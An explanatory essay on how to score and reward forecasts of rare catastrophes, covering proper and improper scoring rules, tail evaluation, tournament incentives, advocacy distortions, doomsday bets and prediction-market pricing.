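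When the probabilities differ between bins, researchers often calculate the intervals by assuming that the average score difference follows a bell curve, but Serafini and colleagues found this assumption unreliable for the Brier score. Bins are also not independent, so the team suggests the Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the average score difference by an estimate of its uncertainty that allows for correlation over time. *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024) recommends a version of the test for Italy that first combines the scores across the map. Better tests estimate the uncertainty more accurately, but the record is still short. Dimer de Oliveira (2012), in *Power of earthquake cluster detection tests*, argues that large earthquakes are so infrequent, and catalogues so short, that standard tests could easily miss real clustering worldwide.

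Seismologists also found that one of their scores was improper. The parimutuel gambling score treats forecasters as gamblers who share a pot. A forecaster who gives the event probability p receives p/m − 1 if it happens and (1 − p)/(1 − m) − 1 if it doesn't, where m is the average of all the forecasts. If the true probability is q, the expected reward is (p − m)(q − m)/(m(1 − m)).

Suppose the true probability is 0.1 per cent and three forecasters say 0, 0.1 and 0.5 per cent. Their average, 0.2 per cent, is too high, so the score rewards forecasters for going below the average. The one who says 0 can expect twice the reward of the one who states the truth. Serafini and colleagues prove that the score is proper when two forecasters compete directly, but not when three or more do. It is also improper when organisers rank models by their results against a shared reference model. In their example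 with 10,000 bins and a reference forecast of 0.5 per cent, the true forecast of 0.1 per cent almost never won, while a forecast a third as large won 33 per cent of the time.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Because disasters are rare, people often judge forecasters by whether they predicted the ones that happened, and ignore the uneventful years. Newspapers do this after financial crashes, and courts have done it too. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

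Judging forecasters only on the catastrophes that happened rewards anyone who always predicts disaster. Suppose there are ten coups in 1,000 country-years. One analyst gives each country a 1 per cent chance every year, and another gives each a 90 per cent chance. On the ten coups alone, the first has a Brier score of 0.98 and the second has 0.01, where lower is better. Over all 1,000 cases, the first scores 0.0099 and the second 0.80.

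*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) named the problem and showed that it also affects forecasts of quantities. In its simulation, a perfect forecaster knew the average around which each observation would vary, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to that average every time. This was a large bias, because the observations had a standard deviation of 1. Over 10,000 observations, the perfect forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. But among observations in roughly the top 5 per cent, the extremist's average error was lower, at 1.16 compared with 1.35. The effect disappeared when the outcomes were highly predictable, but catastrophes are not highly predictable.

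Multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome generally makes it improper, so forecasters score best by exaggerating the chance of the outcomes with the most weight. If only disasters are scored, the best answer to a yes-or-no question is always 100 per cent. The organiser can fix this by also scoring the years without a disaster. To emphasise large values of a quantity, such as a death toll, the organiser needs a different kind of weighting, which starts with a score for the whole range of possible values.

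### Scoring the size of a disaster

A question about whether a disaster will kill a million people treats a toll of 900,000 exactly like a toll of 1,000. An organiser can use more of the evidence by asking for a distribution. For every possible toll z, the forecaster gives the probability F(z) that the actual toll, y, will be no higher. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is then

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

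where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the toll was no higher than z and 0 if it was. At each z, the squared term is the Brier score for a yes-or-no question about that threshold. The CRPS adds up these scores over all thresholds, and lower is better.

Scoring forecasts of the whole range of death tolls can take far less data than scoring forecasts of a single threshold. Suppose that among disasters killing at least 1,000 people, one in ten kills at least 10,000, one in 100 kills at least 100,000, and so on. Clara forecasts exactly this. Dan thinks that each tenfold increase in the toll makes a disaster about 22 times rarer, so he gives a toll of at least a million a probability of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000. If they forecast only whether each disaster will kill at least a million people, Clara needs about 20,000 disasters for a two-standard-deviation lead under the Brier score. If they forecast the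 full distribution and are scored with the CRPS on the logarithm of the death toll, she needs about 240. There is a 79 per cent chance that none of those 240 disasters kills a million people, but Clara can still build her lead because Dan is also wrong about the probabilities of smaller tolls, such as 5,000 or 50,000, which are much more common.

This works only if forecasters who are wrong about the largest disasters are also wrong about smaller ones. If Dan agreed with Clara about the chance of every toll up to 100,000 and underestimated only the chance of larger ones, we couldn't detect his mistake by scoring him on smaller disasters. The assumption seems reasonable for floods or earthquakes, where the same physical process produces events of many sizes. It is much weaker for an engineered pandemic, which might differ from natural outbreaks in its cause as well as its size, and weaker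 still for an AI catastrophe with no smaller precedents.

The example also had to use logarithms because the CRPS needs forecasts with a finite average, and with such a heavy tail the average death toll is infinite. *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference* (Bladt and Øhlenschlæger, 2026) shows that standard significance tests on the CRPS also need a finite variance, at least for the power-law tails it covers. Taking logarithms solves both problems here, but it changes which errors matter by giving a threshold of 1,000 deaths a thousand times as much weight as a threshold of a million.

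Clara and Dan forecast how bad a disaster would be once it had killed 1,000 people, but a planner also needs to know how often disasters reach that size. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) tests the two separately, because a forecaster can be right about the severity of extreme events and badly wrong about their frequency.

### Weighted scores and weak evidence

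The threshold-weighted CRPS multiplies the squared term at each threshold by a weight, w(z), which the organiser fixes in advance. If w(z) is 1 above a million deaths and 0 below, the score depends only on the forecast for tolls above a million. The score stays proper because the weight depends on the threshold, not on what happened, and it still penalises anyone who predicted a disaster in a year without one. When Lerch and colleagues applied this score to their simulation, with all the weight on the top 5 per cent of the range, the perfect forecaster scored 0.018 and the extremist 0.575.

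Weighting solves the forecaster's dilemma but often worsens the shortage of data, because it discards evidence from ordinary outcomes. Lerch and colleagues tested this by drawing observations from a normal distribution and comparing the correct forecast with one that had fatter tails. They chose the sample sizes so that about five observations would fall in the tail region. When that region was extreme, they identified the better forecast far more often with the ordinary log score than with the weighted scores.

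The Neyman–Pearson lemma explains why. If one of two fully specified forecasts is true, the most powerful test compares the probabilities they gave to all the data, which is nearly what the log score does. The lemma doesn't apply when both forecasts are wrong, as they usually are, so Lerch and colleagues also tested that case. They drew 100 observations from a heavy-tailed distribution and compared a thin-tailed forecast with one halfway between it and the truth. As they moved the threshold further out, the weighted scores almost stopped detecting the better forecast, and two of the three increasingly favored the thin-tailed one.

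If no observation exceeds the threshold, the threshold-weighted CRPS depends only on the forecasts, and the forecaster who gave the smaller tail probabilities wins. Dan won the 100-question tournament for the same reason. In another simulation, two of the weighted scores did better at high thresholds, but the better forecast also had the thinner tail, and Lerch and colleagues suspect this was why it won.

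### Can any score judge the far tail?

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove a more fundamental limit, which applies to every proper scoring rule with finite expected scores, including the weighted ones. A forecast can greatly overstate the chance of the most extreme death tolls and still have almost the same expected score as the true distribution. One such forecast mixes the true distribution with a one-in-a-million chance of drawing from a distribution with a much heavier tail, which dominates far enough out. Making the added chance smaller brings the two expected scores as close together as one likes, but the tail remains just as heavy.

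The theorem is less damaging than the paper's title suggests. A strictly proper rule still gives the true distribution a better expected score than the mixture, even if the difference is too small to detect in practice. The one-in-a-million mixture changes the probability of exceeding any particular toll by at most one in a million, which hardly matters for a 1 per cent risk but matters a great deal for a risk of about one in a million. Brehmer and Strokorb also point out that users often care less about the ultimate shape of a tail than about quantities that scores can assess more easily, such as a high quantile (for example, the toll that only one disaster in 1,000 exceeds).

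Allen and colleagues later showed that the limit holds even for a whole set of scoring rules, and proposed a check called tail calibration as a way around it. The check compares how often outcomes exceeded a high threshold with how often the forecasts implied they would, then tests whether the sizes of those excesses match the forecasts. Unlike a single score, it can show whether a forecaster's tails are too light or too heavy. But it still needs outcomes above the threshold, and Allen and colleagues demonstrated it on European rainfall, which has plenty of them.

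Bladt and Øhlenschlæger apply existing scoring rules to transformed data. They take only the largest observations, divide each by the largest value left out, and score power laws with different tails against the resulting ratios. In simulations, they tested whether the correct tail would get the best log score out of four candidates. With 100,000 observations from one family of distributions, it did in every sample. For a second family, it did so consistently only when they used a small top fraction of the observations. With 1,000 observations, using a smaller top fraction did not reliably identify the correct tail in either family. An insurer may have enough claims for this method, but no list of wars or pandemics has anywhere near 100,000 entries.

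## When do prizes, reputation and advocacy pull forecasters away from honest small probabilities?

A proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts only if forecasters care solely about their expected score, and most tournaments give them other incentives. Money, titles and job offers go to those who rank highest, so an ambitious forecaster reports whatever probability is most likely to outscore everyone else, which for rare events is often zero.

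### One prize for the best score

Suppose ten people enter a tournament with fifty independent questions, and the best total score wins $10,000. Each question is about an event with a true probability of 1 per cent, and all ten people know this. Nine of them report 1 per cent, but Paul reports 0 every time. The chance that none of the events happens is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5 per cent, and in that case Paul has a perfect score and wins the prize. If he had been honest, he would have tied with the others and had a 10 per cent chance of winning.

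The log score doesn't deter Paul. If even one event happens, his total falls to minus infinity and he finishes last, but last place pays the same as second. Banning very low entries doesn't help either. If the lowest permitted forecast is 0.1 per cent, he can enter that and still win whenever nothing happens.

Suppose that Rosa, one of the other nine, says 2 per cent throughout. If at least one event happens, she beats everyone who said 1 per cent, under both the Brier and the log score. Paul wins if nothing happens and Rosa wins if anything does, so the eight honest forecasters can't win. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem for an event with a 50 per cent chance. Alice correctly says 50 per cent, but always loses to either Bob, who says 90, or Charlie, who says 10.

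Paul's trick gets riskier as the organiser adds questions. If his nine rivals are all honest, lying improves his chance of winning under the log score until there are about 230 questions, when the chance that none of the events happens falls below 10 per cent. Under the Brier score he would still have a 33 per cent chance of winning with 230 questions, because a single event isn't enough to put the honest forecasters ahead.

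Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, proved that making a tournament longer does not guarantee that everyone will be honest. In their model, one forecaster knows the bias of every coin, while the others know nothing and report 50 per cent. If the coins are biased enough and there are more than 21 of them, the expert should report a number halfway between the truth and 50 per cent. This hedged report wins in every case where an honest one would, and in some others. Monroe and colleagues compare the expert to a sports team that slows the game down to protect its lead, while the team that is behind tries long shots.

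Forecasters who want to beat a rival can gain by moving their forecasts towards the rival's, which can push small probabilities up. Suppose an expert knows that the risk is 1 per cent on each of fifty questions, and her only rival always says 10 per cent. Under the Brier score, the forecaster closer to the actual frequency wins. If the expert says 1 per cent, she wins as long as no more than two events happen, which has a 98.6 per cent chance. If she says 9.9 per cent, she wins with up to four events, which raises her chance above 99.9 per cent but makes her forecasts nearly as wrong as her rival's. In practice she wouldn't know her rival's forecasts exactly, and Monroe and colleagues show that two contestants stay close to their true beliefs when they are uncertain enough about each other and about the outcomes.

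Real forecasters do try to maximise their rank. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on US college basketball run by the data-science company Kaggle, later said he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games. He then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five, which paid a prize. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, point out that this also wastes effort, because contestants spend time predicting each other instead of the events.

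*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) simulated 10,000 tournaments of ten yes-or-no questions. The most successful group was skilled forecasters who moved their answer on the question closest to 50 per cent to 0 or 100 at random. Honest forecasters with the same skill reached the top five less often than any other group, including the unskilled one.

The prospect of being named a superforecaster can distort forecasts as much as money can. Good Judgment Open recruits superforecasters from the top 2 per cent of its users, so someone who wants the title gains nothing from a good score just below that cutoff. A forecaster can also enter many contests and publicise only the best result.

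### What was wrong with the platforms, and what has changed

In 2021, Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell, a platform started at Georgetown University, used a scoring rule that was improper even for people who cared only about their expected score. It averaged a forecaster's Brier scores over the days a question was open. But a question about whether something will happen before a deadline closes early if it happens, so the average then covers only the days before the event. This rewards forecasters for overstating the chance that something will happen soon.

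Sempere and Lawsen describe a question with a 10 per cent chance of resolving yes within two weeks, which otherwise resolves no after a year. The forecast with the best expected score for the first two weeks is 74 per cent. The distortion can be even larger for rare events. If a two-year question has a 1 per cent chance of resolving yes on the first day and no chance afterwards, the best-scoring first-day forecast is 88 per cent. (The paper says 99.86 per cent, but its own formula gives 88.) Few risks are that concentrated, although Sempere and Lawsen suggest that the start of the Cuban missile crisis might have been similar. Even if a 1 per cent risk is spread evenly over a year, the best-scoring forecast on the first day is about 6 per cent.

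The solution is to average scores over the question's whole scheduled life, counting the days after an early resolution as zero. Metaculus already did this in 2021, and its *Scores FAQ* shows that it still does. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had pointed out the flaw during the IARPA tournament, but that the other participants had voted not to fix it. It also said its in-house platform for superforecasters used a proper rule. CSET-Foretell passed to RAND, a US research organisation, which has closed it and left a read-only archive.

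Metaculus also changed its prizes in March 2024 and now bases them on Peer scores, which measure how far a forecaster's log score is above the average of everyone else's. Each person with a positive total gets a share of the prize pool proportional to the square of that total, which spreads the money more widely than a single prize would. In a recent 21-question student contest run by RAND and Metaculus, the top five received between $615 and $927.

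Metaculus calls this method "essentially proper" for a large enough number of independent questions, but fifty questions about 1 per cent risks would not be enough. If Paul enters 0.1 per cent every time and his rivals all enter 1 per cent, he alone has a positive total when none of the fifty events happens, so he takes the whole pool 60.5 per cent of the time, as before. The example is extreme because his rivals all give the same answers. In a tournament with plenty of ordinary questions, other people would also have positive totals and Paul would gain much less.

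Some scoring systems encourage forecasters to avoid the questions that matter. A forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.09 would expect to worsen it by answering any question with a true probability between 10 and 90 per cent, even if they knew that probability exactly. This pushes people towards rare events, where good scores are easy to get. But a platform that averages each person's lead over the crowd discourages them from forecasting rare events. Sempere mentions a 2020 question about whether China's Three Gorges Dam would fail within months. The crowd said 3 per cent, so a forecaster who correctly said almost 0 would have beaten it by only 0.0018 on the doubled Brier scale, lowering their average if they usually beat the crowd by more.

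A developer at Cultivate Labs, the company that built the software for both Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell, replied that such cases were rare and that getting people to forecast at all had been a much bigger problem. CSET-Foretell added up the leads instead of averaging them, which removes the reason to skip the dam question but gives forecasters very little reason to research it. A better solution, which Sempere helped test on the Foretold platform, is to multiply the scores on important questions by a fixed amount. This keeps the scoring rule proper as long as the organiser sets the multiplier in advance.

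Competition also discourages people from sharing what they know. In a Metaculus tournament on AI progress with a $50,000 prize, the organisers began requiring at least three comments from each participant. One of the site's top ten forecasters told Sempere and Lawsen that they had commented less over time because not sharing was better for them. The RAND contest offered separate prizes for good comments, and RAND asked for a written reason with every forecast on its platform. The platform's archive contains 183,752 written reasons for 200,901 forecasts. A forecaster who wants to win can still leave the most useful fact out of a comment or written reason.

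Lawsen, who was in the top 50 on Metaculus, thought that in 2021 a new user could probably have reached the top 100 within a few months by copying the community's median on every question. Many tournament questions now hide the median at first, and some give extra weight to forecasts made during this period. Copying still works once the median is shown, because it usually beats most of the forecasters who contributed to it.

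The lowest permitted probability is still a problem for catastrophes. Metaculus accepts only forecasts between 0.1 and 99.9 per cent, which keeps the log score finite. Someone who thinks a risk is 1 in 10,000 therefore has to enter at least 0.1 per cent, ten times their estimate. Someone who thinks it is 1 in a million faces the same minimum. RAND's platform accepted forecasts from 0 to 100 per cent, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024). But in 2021 Cultivate Labs' software accepted only whole percentages, so the lowest forecast above zero was 1 per cent.

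### Paying for honesty

Paying everyone according to their score restores properness, but it is expensive and the incentive is tiny when the events are rare. If an organiser pays $100 times one minus the Brier score on each of the fifty questions, each forecaster will receive almost $5,000, yet Paul will lose only 50 cents on average by saying 0 instead of 1 per cent on every question. Witkowski and colleagues add that a single large prize attracts more attention and is easier to administer than many small payments.

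They also prove that no contest can be strictly truthful if the forecasts and outcomes completely determine the winner. Such a contest has a limited number of possible results, but forecasters can report infinitely many probabilities, so some lies must do as well as the truth. Their solution is a lottery. With n forecasters and scores between 0 and 1, where higher is better, the chance that a forecaster wins is

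1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others).

A forecaster can't affect the other scores, so they can improve this chance only by raising their own expected score. Under a proper scoring rule, that expected score is highest when they report the probability they actually believe. With several questions, the organiser averages these chances.

In Paul's tournament, honesty would give him a 10 per cent chance of winning, and saying 0 would give him 9.999 per cent. He no longer gains by lying, but with a $10,000 prize, honesty raises his expected winnings by only 10 cents. The log score would penalise zeros more heavily, but it has no lower limit, so it doesn't fit the formula. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no truthful contest can always give the forecaster with the better log score a better chance of winning.

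A bounded scoring rule that is sensitive to small probabilities avoids much of this problem. The softened log score described earlier, with α = 1 and ε set to one in a million, has a maximum penalty of 12.8, so the organiser can rescale the score to run from 0 to 1. Honesty would then be worth about $6.40 to Paul, which is 64 times as much as under the Brier score but still not much for answering fifty questions.

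The main drawback of the lottery is that the best forecaster usually loses. With n forecasters, no one can have more than a 2/n chance of winning, so a perfect forecaster with nine very poor rivals would win at most one time in five. Witkowski and colleagues therefore suggest running a separate lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent questions, this finds the best forecaster, but Frongillo and colleagues show that the number of questions has to grow slightly faster than the number of forecasters.

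Frongillo and colleagues propose a contest that needs fewer questions. It draws one winner, with odds that rise smoothly with total scores, and the number of questions it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of forecasters. But it guarantees only that sensible forecasters will report a number within some fixed distance of their true belief. A distance of one percentage point would hardly matter for an election, but it would allow a forecaster who believes a risk is 1 per cent to report 0.

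The guarantee of finding a good forecaster has a similar weakness. The number of questions required is proportional to 1/ε², where ε is now the largest acceptable gap in average squared error between the winner and the best forecaster. Saying 0 instead of a correct 1 per cent raises the expected squared error by only 0.0001, so the formula implies hundreds of millions of questions in the worst case. The earlier calculations for rare events gave thousands, but even that is far more than any real tournament has.

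A lottery also can't remove the competition for reputation, because forecasters will still want to top the list if the organiser publishes the scores. Sempere and Lawsen suggest keeping the winners anonymous, but then the organiser might have to offer more money to replace the lost prestige.

### Forecasters who want to change policy

Some forecasters care more about getting a government to act than about winning. Karger and colleagues imagine policy-makers who ignore a risk to a billion lives unless its probability reaches a "noticeability threshold" of, say, 1 per cent. A forecaster who believes the risk is 0.5 per cent can reach the threshold by reporting 1 per cent instead. If the organiser pays $1,000 per point, this lie costs the forecaster an average of 2.5 cents under the Brier score and about $1.55 under the log score. Such a small loss won't deter anyone who thinks the lie might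 help save a billion lives, especially if they doubt that money would be of any use after the disaster.

Skewing the scores wouldn't necessarily help, even though the scholars who want to do so are right that missing a real catastrophe is much worse than raising a false alarm. Suppose the organiser multiplies the Brier penalty by ten whenever the event happens. The rule is now improper: a forecaster who believes the risk is 0.1 per cent minimises her expected penalty by reporting 0.99 per cent. If everyone made this adjustment, policy-makers could reverse it, but the skew would have gained them nothing. In practice some people would adjust fully and others partly or not at all, so nobody could tell whether a forecaster who reported 1 per cent believed the risk was 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent.

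A proper rule with steeper weights would avoid this confusion. But it would not raise an honest forecast of 0.5 per cent, so policy-makers with a 1 per cent threshold would still ignore that forecast.

Karger and colleagues defend proper rules as a "methodological firewall" between accuracy and advocacy, and warn that inflated forecasts would damage researchers' credibility. The credibility argument is good when the same people will advise the same government for decades, because once officials expect exaggeration, they will discount even honest alarming forecasts. It is much weaker for people who expect a catastrophe within a few years, because they have little use for credibility after that. Karger and colleagues expect such people to be the strongest supporters of skewed scores, so the argument is least likely to persuade the forecasters most tempted to exaggerate.

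Advocates can also lie by understating risks. A company that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to do this for its own products, and a tournament would take far longer to expose it than an alarmist. Skewing the scores wouldn't help until a disaster happened.

Policy-makers shouldn't use a fixed threshold of 1 per cent, because even a 0.5 per cent chance of losing a billion lives is an expected loss of five million. Whether a risk reaches the threshold also depends on the period in the question. A constant risk of 0.2 per cent a year is below 1 per cent for a single year but about 2 per cent over a decade. An advocate who helps to write the questions can therefore get a risk noticed, or ignored, without misstating any probability. The firewall has to cover the choice of questions as well as the answers. Organisers could help by asking about several periods.

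Karger and colleagues also suggest asking forecasters to estimate the probability of the disaster with and without each policy, so that policy-makers can compare the reduction in risk per dollar spent. Halving a risk of 1 in 1,000 would then count for 100 times as much as halving a risk of 1 in 100,000, and neither would have to pass a threshold. To check whether forecasters' values had influenced their estimates, an organiser could describe a $10 billion asteroid-monitoring system to one group as an existing programme and to another as a new proposal. Both groups should estimate the same effect on the risk. But advocates could exaggerate this effect too, and their estimates would be even harder to check, because nobody can observe the world both with and without the policy.

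## Can anyone be paid for predicting a catastrophe that nobody survives?

The payment schemes described so far work only if a dollar is worth the same to the forecaster whatever happens. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could kill the forecaster or make money nearly worthless. A forecaster who could never spend the reward for a correct warning has little reason to give one.

### How a discounted reward changes the report

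Let k be the value of a dollar to the forecaster if the catastrophe happens, as a fraction of its value if it doesn't. The forecaster believes that the probability is q and reports p. Write S₁(p) for the payment if the catastrophe happens and S₀(p) for the payment if it doesn't. The payment's expected value to the forecaster is

kq·S₁(p) + (1 − q)·S₀(p).

Dividing this by kq + 1 − q doesn't change which report is best, but it turns the two weights into probabilities that add up to 1. The forecaster therefore behaves exactly like someone with an ordinary reward who believes that the probability is

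kq/(kq + 1 − q).

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, that number is the best report. The proof relies only on this property, so switching from the Brier score to the log score or to steeper weights does not change the best report.

| Belief | Best report, k = 0.5 | Best report, k = 0.1 | Best report, k = 0.01 | Best report, k = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 33 per cent | 9.1 per cent | 0.99 per cent | 0 |
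| 10 per cent | 5.3 per cent | 1.1 per cent | 0.11 per cent | 0 |
| 1 per cent | 0.50 per cent | 0.10 per cent | 0.010 per cent | 0 |

With k at 0.1, a forecaster who believes the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent does best to report 1.1 per cent. If the catastrophe would kill the forecaster, k may be zero, and then the best report is zero whatever they believe. Fines don't help either, because the forecaster wouldn't be alive to pay them.

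An organiser who knew k could correct for it by multiplying all payments by 1/k if the catastrophe happens. But k differs between people and nobody can observe it. A report of 0.1 per cent could come from someone who believes 1 per cent and has a k of 0.1, or from someone who believes 0.1 per cent and values money equally whether or not the catastrophe happens. If k is zero, no multiplier can correct for it.

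*Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, by Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler (1988, reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld 2012), is the classic treatment of this problem. Kadane and Winkler showed that a forecaster's values can distort stated probabilities both through the payment and through whatever else the forecaster stands to gain or lose from the event. Keeping the payments small, a common remedy for risk aversion, therefore doesn't solve the problem. In 1995 the economists Edi Karni and Zvi Safra even called the experimental elicitation of subjective probabilities impossible. Choices about money reveal only the combination of k and q, so an experimenter needs some other way to learn k.

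Prices can also overstate the probability of a disaster that people survive, because they often need money more afterwards. Fortune's *Kalshi tiptoes back into canceled flight markets with JFK airport wager* (2026) describes a contract on the prediction market Kalshi that worked as insurance. A company holding a conference in New York paid $12,000, and a trading firm agreed to pay out $3 million if more than half of the flights at JFK airport were cancelled on two particular days. The price implies a probability of 0.4 per cent. If the company needed a dollar four times as much when its guests were stranded, it would have paid the same price for a risk of only 0.1 per cent.

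### Paying the pessimist first

Someone who predicts human extinction can be paid in advance, because a reward afterwards would be worthless. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan sent $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for US inflation, unless AI outside human control ends the world before 1 January 2030. Under the full terms (Caplan 2017), Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, so a disaster that killed billions but left some survivors there would not count as the end of the world.

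To find the probability at which such a bet breaks even, suppose the pessimist receives A now and repays B after T years if the world survives. Let r be the yearly return, above inflation, that would just persuade them to wait for money if there were no danger. In today's terms the repayment costs B/(1 + r)ᵀ, and the pessimist expects to make it with probability 1 − q. They therefore gain from the bet if q is greater than

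1 − A(1 + r)ᵀ/B.

An optimist with the same r gains if q is below that number. For the 2017 bet, this threshold is 50 per cent if r is zero, 35 per cent if r is 2 per cent and 17 per cent if r is 4 per cent. The threshold falls to zero if r is 5.5 per cent, because $100 invested at that rate would double by 2030 anyway.

Yudkowsky explained under Caplan's post that he made the bet because he had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and he wanted Caplan's luck on the side of human survival. He added that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view about the odds, so it does not show that he believed the chance was above 35 per cent.

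Caplan's side of the bet is even less informative. He called it mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5 per cent. The end of the world would also have wiped out the $100 if he had put it in a savings account, so the chance of doom doesn't affect which choice is better for him. Similarly, a pessimist who can borrow from a bank is choosing between two loans, and wouldn't have to repay either after the end of the world. If the bank charges more than 5.5 per cent and the savings account pays less, both people gain from the bet whatever they think about AI. The economist Scott Sumner commented that, apart from the public debate, the bet was just a loan.

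Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, announced a repeat of the bet with Greg Colbourn, who received $250 and will owe $500 plus inflation if the world survives until 2030. Doubling the money in less than four years amounts to a real interest rate of at least 19 per cent a year. Colbourn had already accepted similar terms in a larger bet, described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. The optimist gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group Colbourn supports, in return for €20,000 plus inflation in January 2028.

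Few people would pay such rates unless they thought doom was likely or wanted publicity, and comments under the same post discuss the bet's value as a signal. The optimist's probability is much harder to infer from the terms. He put the risk of extinction at about 1 in 10 million a year, but someone who put the total risk at 40 per cent could also have gained from them.

Caplan also argues that people who really expected doom would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years, and says he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. This is weak evidence against their sincerity, because someone who gives doom a 50 per cent chance also sees a 50 per cent chance of surviving with the debt, and banks rarely make large unsecured loans that last a decade.

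### Why the method fails at 1 per cent

Prepaid bets can reveal a belief that extinction is more likely than not, but they are useless for small probabilities. Suppose someone wants to borrow $1,000 for ten years and would accept a real interest rate of 2 per cent. If they see no danger of extinction, they will agree to repay up to $1,219. If they see a 1 per cent chance of it, they will agree to repay up to $1,231. Someone who sees no danger but would accept a rate of 2.1 per cent will also agree to repay up to $1,231.

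A small risk q of catastrophe over T years has about the same effect as adding q/T to the yearly interest rate. A 1 per cent risk over ten years adds 0.1 percentage points, and a risk of 1 in 1,000 over the same period adds 0.01. The interest rates people require to wait for money vary by whole percentage points, and nobody knows their own rate to the nearest 0.01 points.

The borrower may also default. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the borrower goes bankrupt or disputes the terms, the lender will want about 5 per cent more back, several times the effect of a 1 per cent extinction risk. One reader of Caplan's first post thought the most important question was whether both sides would remember the bet in 2030 and bother to settle it. Another pointed out that the risk of default depends on the borrower's belief in doom, presumably because someone who expects the world to end has little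 reason to save for the repayment. The lender could ask for security, but a pessimist who has to lock away $1,000 to receive $1,000 gains nothing. A house would work better as security, because the borrower can go on living in it.

### Catastrophe contracts on real markets

Prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket sell "yes" shares that pay $1 if an event happens and "no" shares that pay $1 if it doesn't. People usually read the price of a "yes" share as a probability, so 3 cents means 3 per cent. For a distant catastrophe this can be very misleading, because anyone who buys "no" shares to correct a "yes" price that is too high may wait years for their money.

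Suppose traders are certain that a disaster won't happen in the next ten years, and they could earn 4 per cent a year elsewhere. If the market pays no interest, buying "no" shares and holding them until the end beats that return only if the "yes" price is above 32 cents. A "yes" price of 30 cents could therefore persist even if every informed trader considers the disaster impossible.

Kalshi and Polymarket now both pay some interest. When Kalshi introduced it, Economist Writing Every Day's *Long-Run Prediction Markets Just Got More Accurate* predicted that it would make long-run markets more accurate. Kalshi pays 3.25 per cent on all positions, according to Quantcha's *How the Seahawks Exposed Polymarket’s Long-Term Problem*. If traders could earn 4 per cent elsewhere, the ten-year contract on an impossible disaster could still trade at 7 cents. In March 2026 Polymarket listed 13 questions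 on which it paid 4 per cent, all about elections, political leaders or a ceasefire in Ukraine rather than catastrophes.

Kalshi has a contract on whether a supervolcano will erupt before 2050. Octagon AI's *Will a supervolcano erupt before 2050?* (2026), an automated market summary, put its price at 31.5 cents in April 2026, although no eruption of the largest class has occurred in recorded history. Traders had exchanged only $22,942, including $11 in the previous day. They disagreed about whether a small eruption from a volcano such as Yellowstone would count, so the price may partly reflect the chance of a harmless eruption. Someone sure that the answer was no could have bought "no" shares at about 75 cents, but holding them for almost 24 years would earn only about 1.2 per cent a year on top of Kalshi's interest.

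Short-term contracts have similar problems. Orrery's *Major volcano eruption (VEI ≥6) in 2026?* priced an eruption at least as large as Krakatoa's in 1883 at 10 cents, with only $10 traded in a day. There have been about four eruptions of that size since then, which suggests a yearly risk nearer 3 per cent. Struct's *Will there be exactly 3 confirmed VEI 4 or higher volcanic eruptions* also lists a contract on a new pandemic in 2026, with "no" at 89 per cent and $684,000 traded. Heavier trading doesn't guarantee accurate small probabilities, however. On Kalshi, cheap shares tend to win less often than their prices imply, a pattern called the favourite–longshot bias. Burgi, Deng and Whelan find that modest disagreement between traders and a slight tendency to overstate small probabilities are enough to produce it.

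These forces push up the prices of contracts on survivable disasters. A contract on human extinction would have the opposite problem, because nobody could collect on a "yes" share. The share would be worthless whether or not extinction happened, except to someone hoping to resell it first. Paying interest would make it easier for traders betting on "no" to push the price to zero. That would be the right price for the share, but nobody could learn anything about the risk from it.

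### Payoffs for causing harm

Cheap shares can also reward traders for causing the disaster. If "yes" costs 1 cent and there are enough sellers, $10,000 buys a million shares, which pay $1 million if the disaster happens. A small payment based on a scoring rule is much safer. If an organiser pays $100 times one minus the Brier score, an honest forecaster of a 1 per cent risk expects $99.01, while one who causes the disaster and forecasts it with certainty gets $100.

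In March 2026 Polymarket removed a contract on whether a nuclear weapon would detonate by 31 March, 30 June or the end of the year. The Block's *Polymarket removes nuclear detonation market after backlash* (2026) puts the amount traded at $650,000 or more, and 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026* at close to $1 million. Nobody would start a nuclear war for that much money, but an official who controls the date of a smaller attack could profit by moving it to just before a deadline, or by knowing when it will happen. Holman, in *Public Citizen Comment to CFTC on Regulating Prediction Markets*, objects to war contracts for both reasons.

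There is already some evidence for the second worry. Overton and Pan (2026), in *Why Did Polymarket Trading Surge an Hour Before the Iran War Started?*, report a spike in bets on the war shortly before the US strikes began. The timing doesn't prove that insiders were trading. If they were, their bets made the price more accurate, but an hour's notice is of little use to anyone trying to prevent a war.

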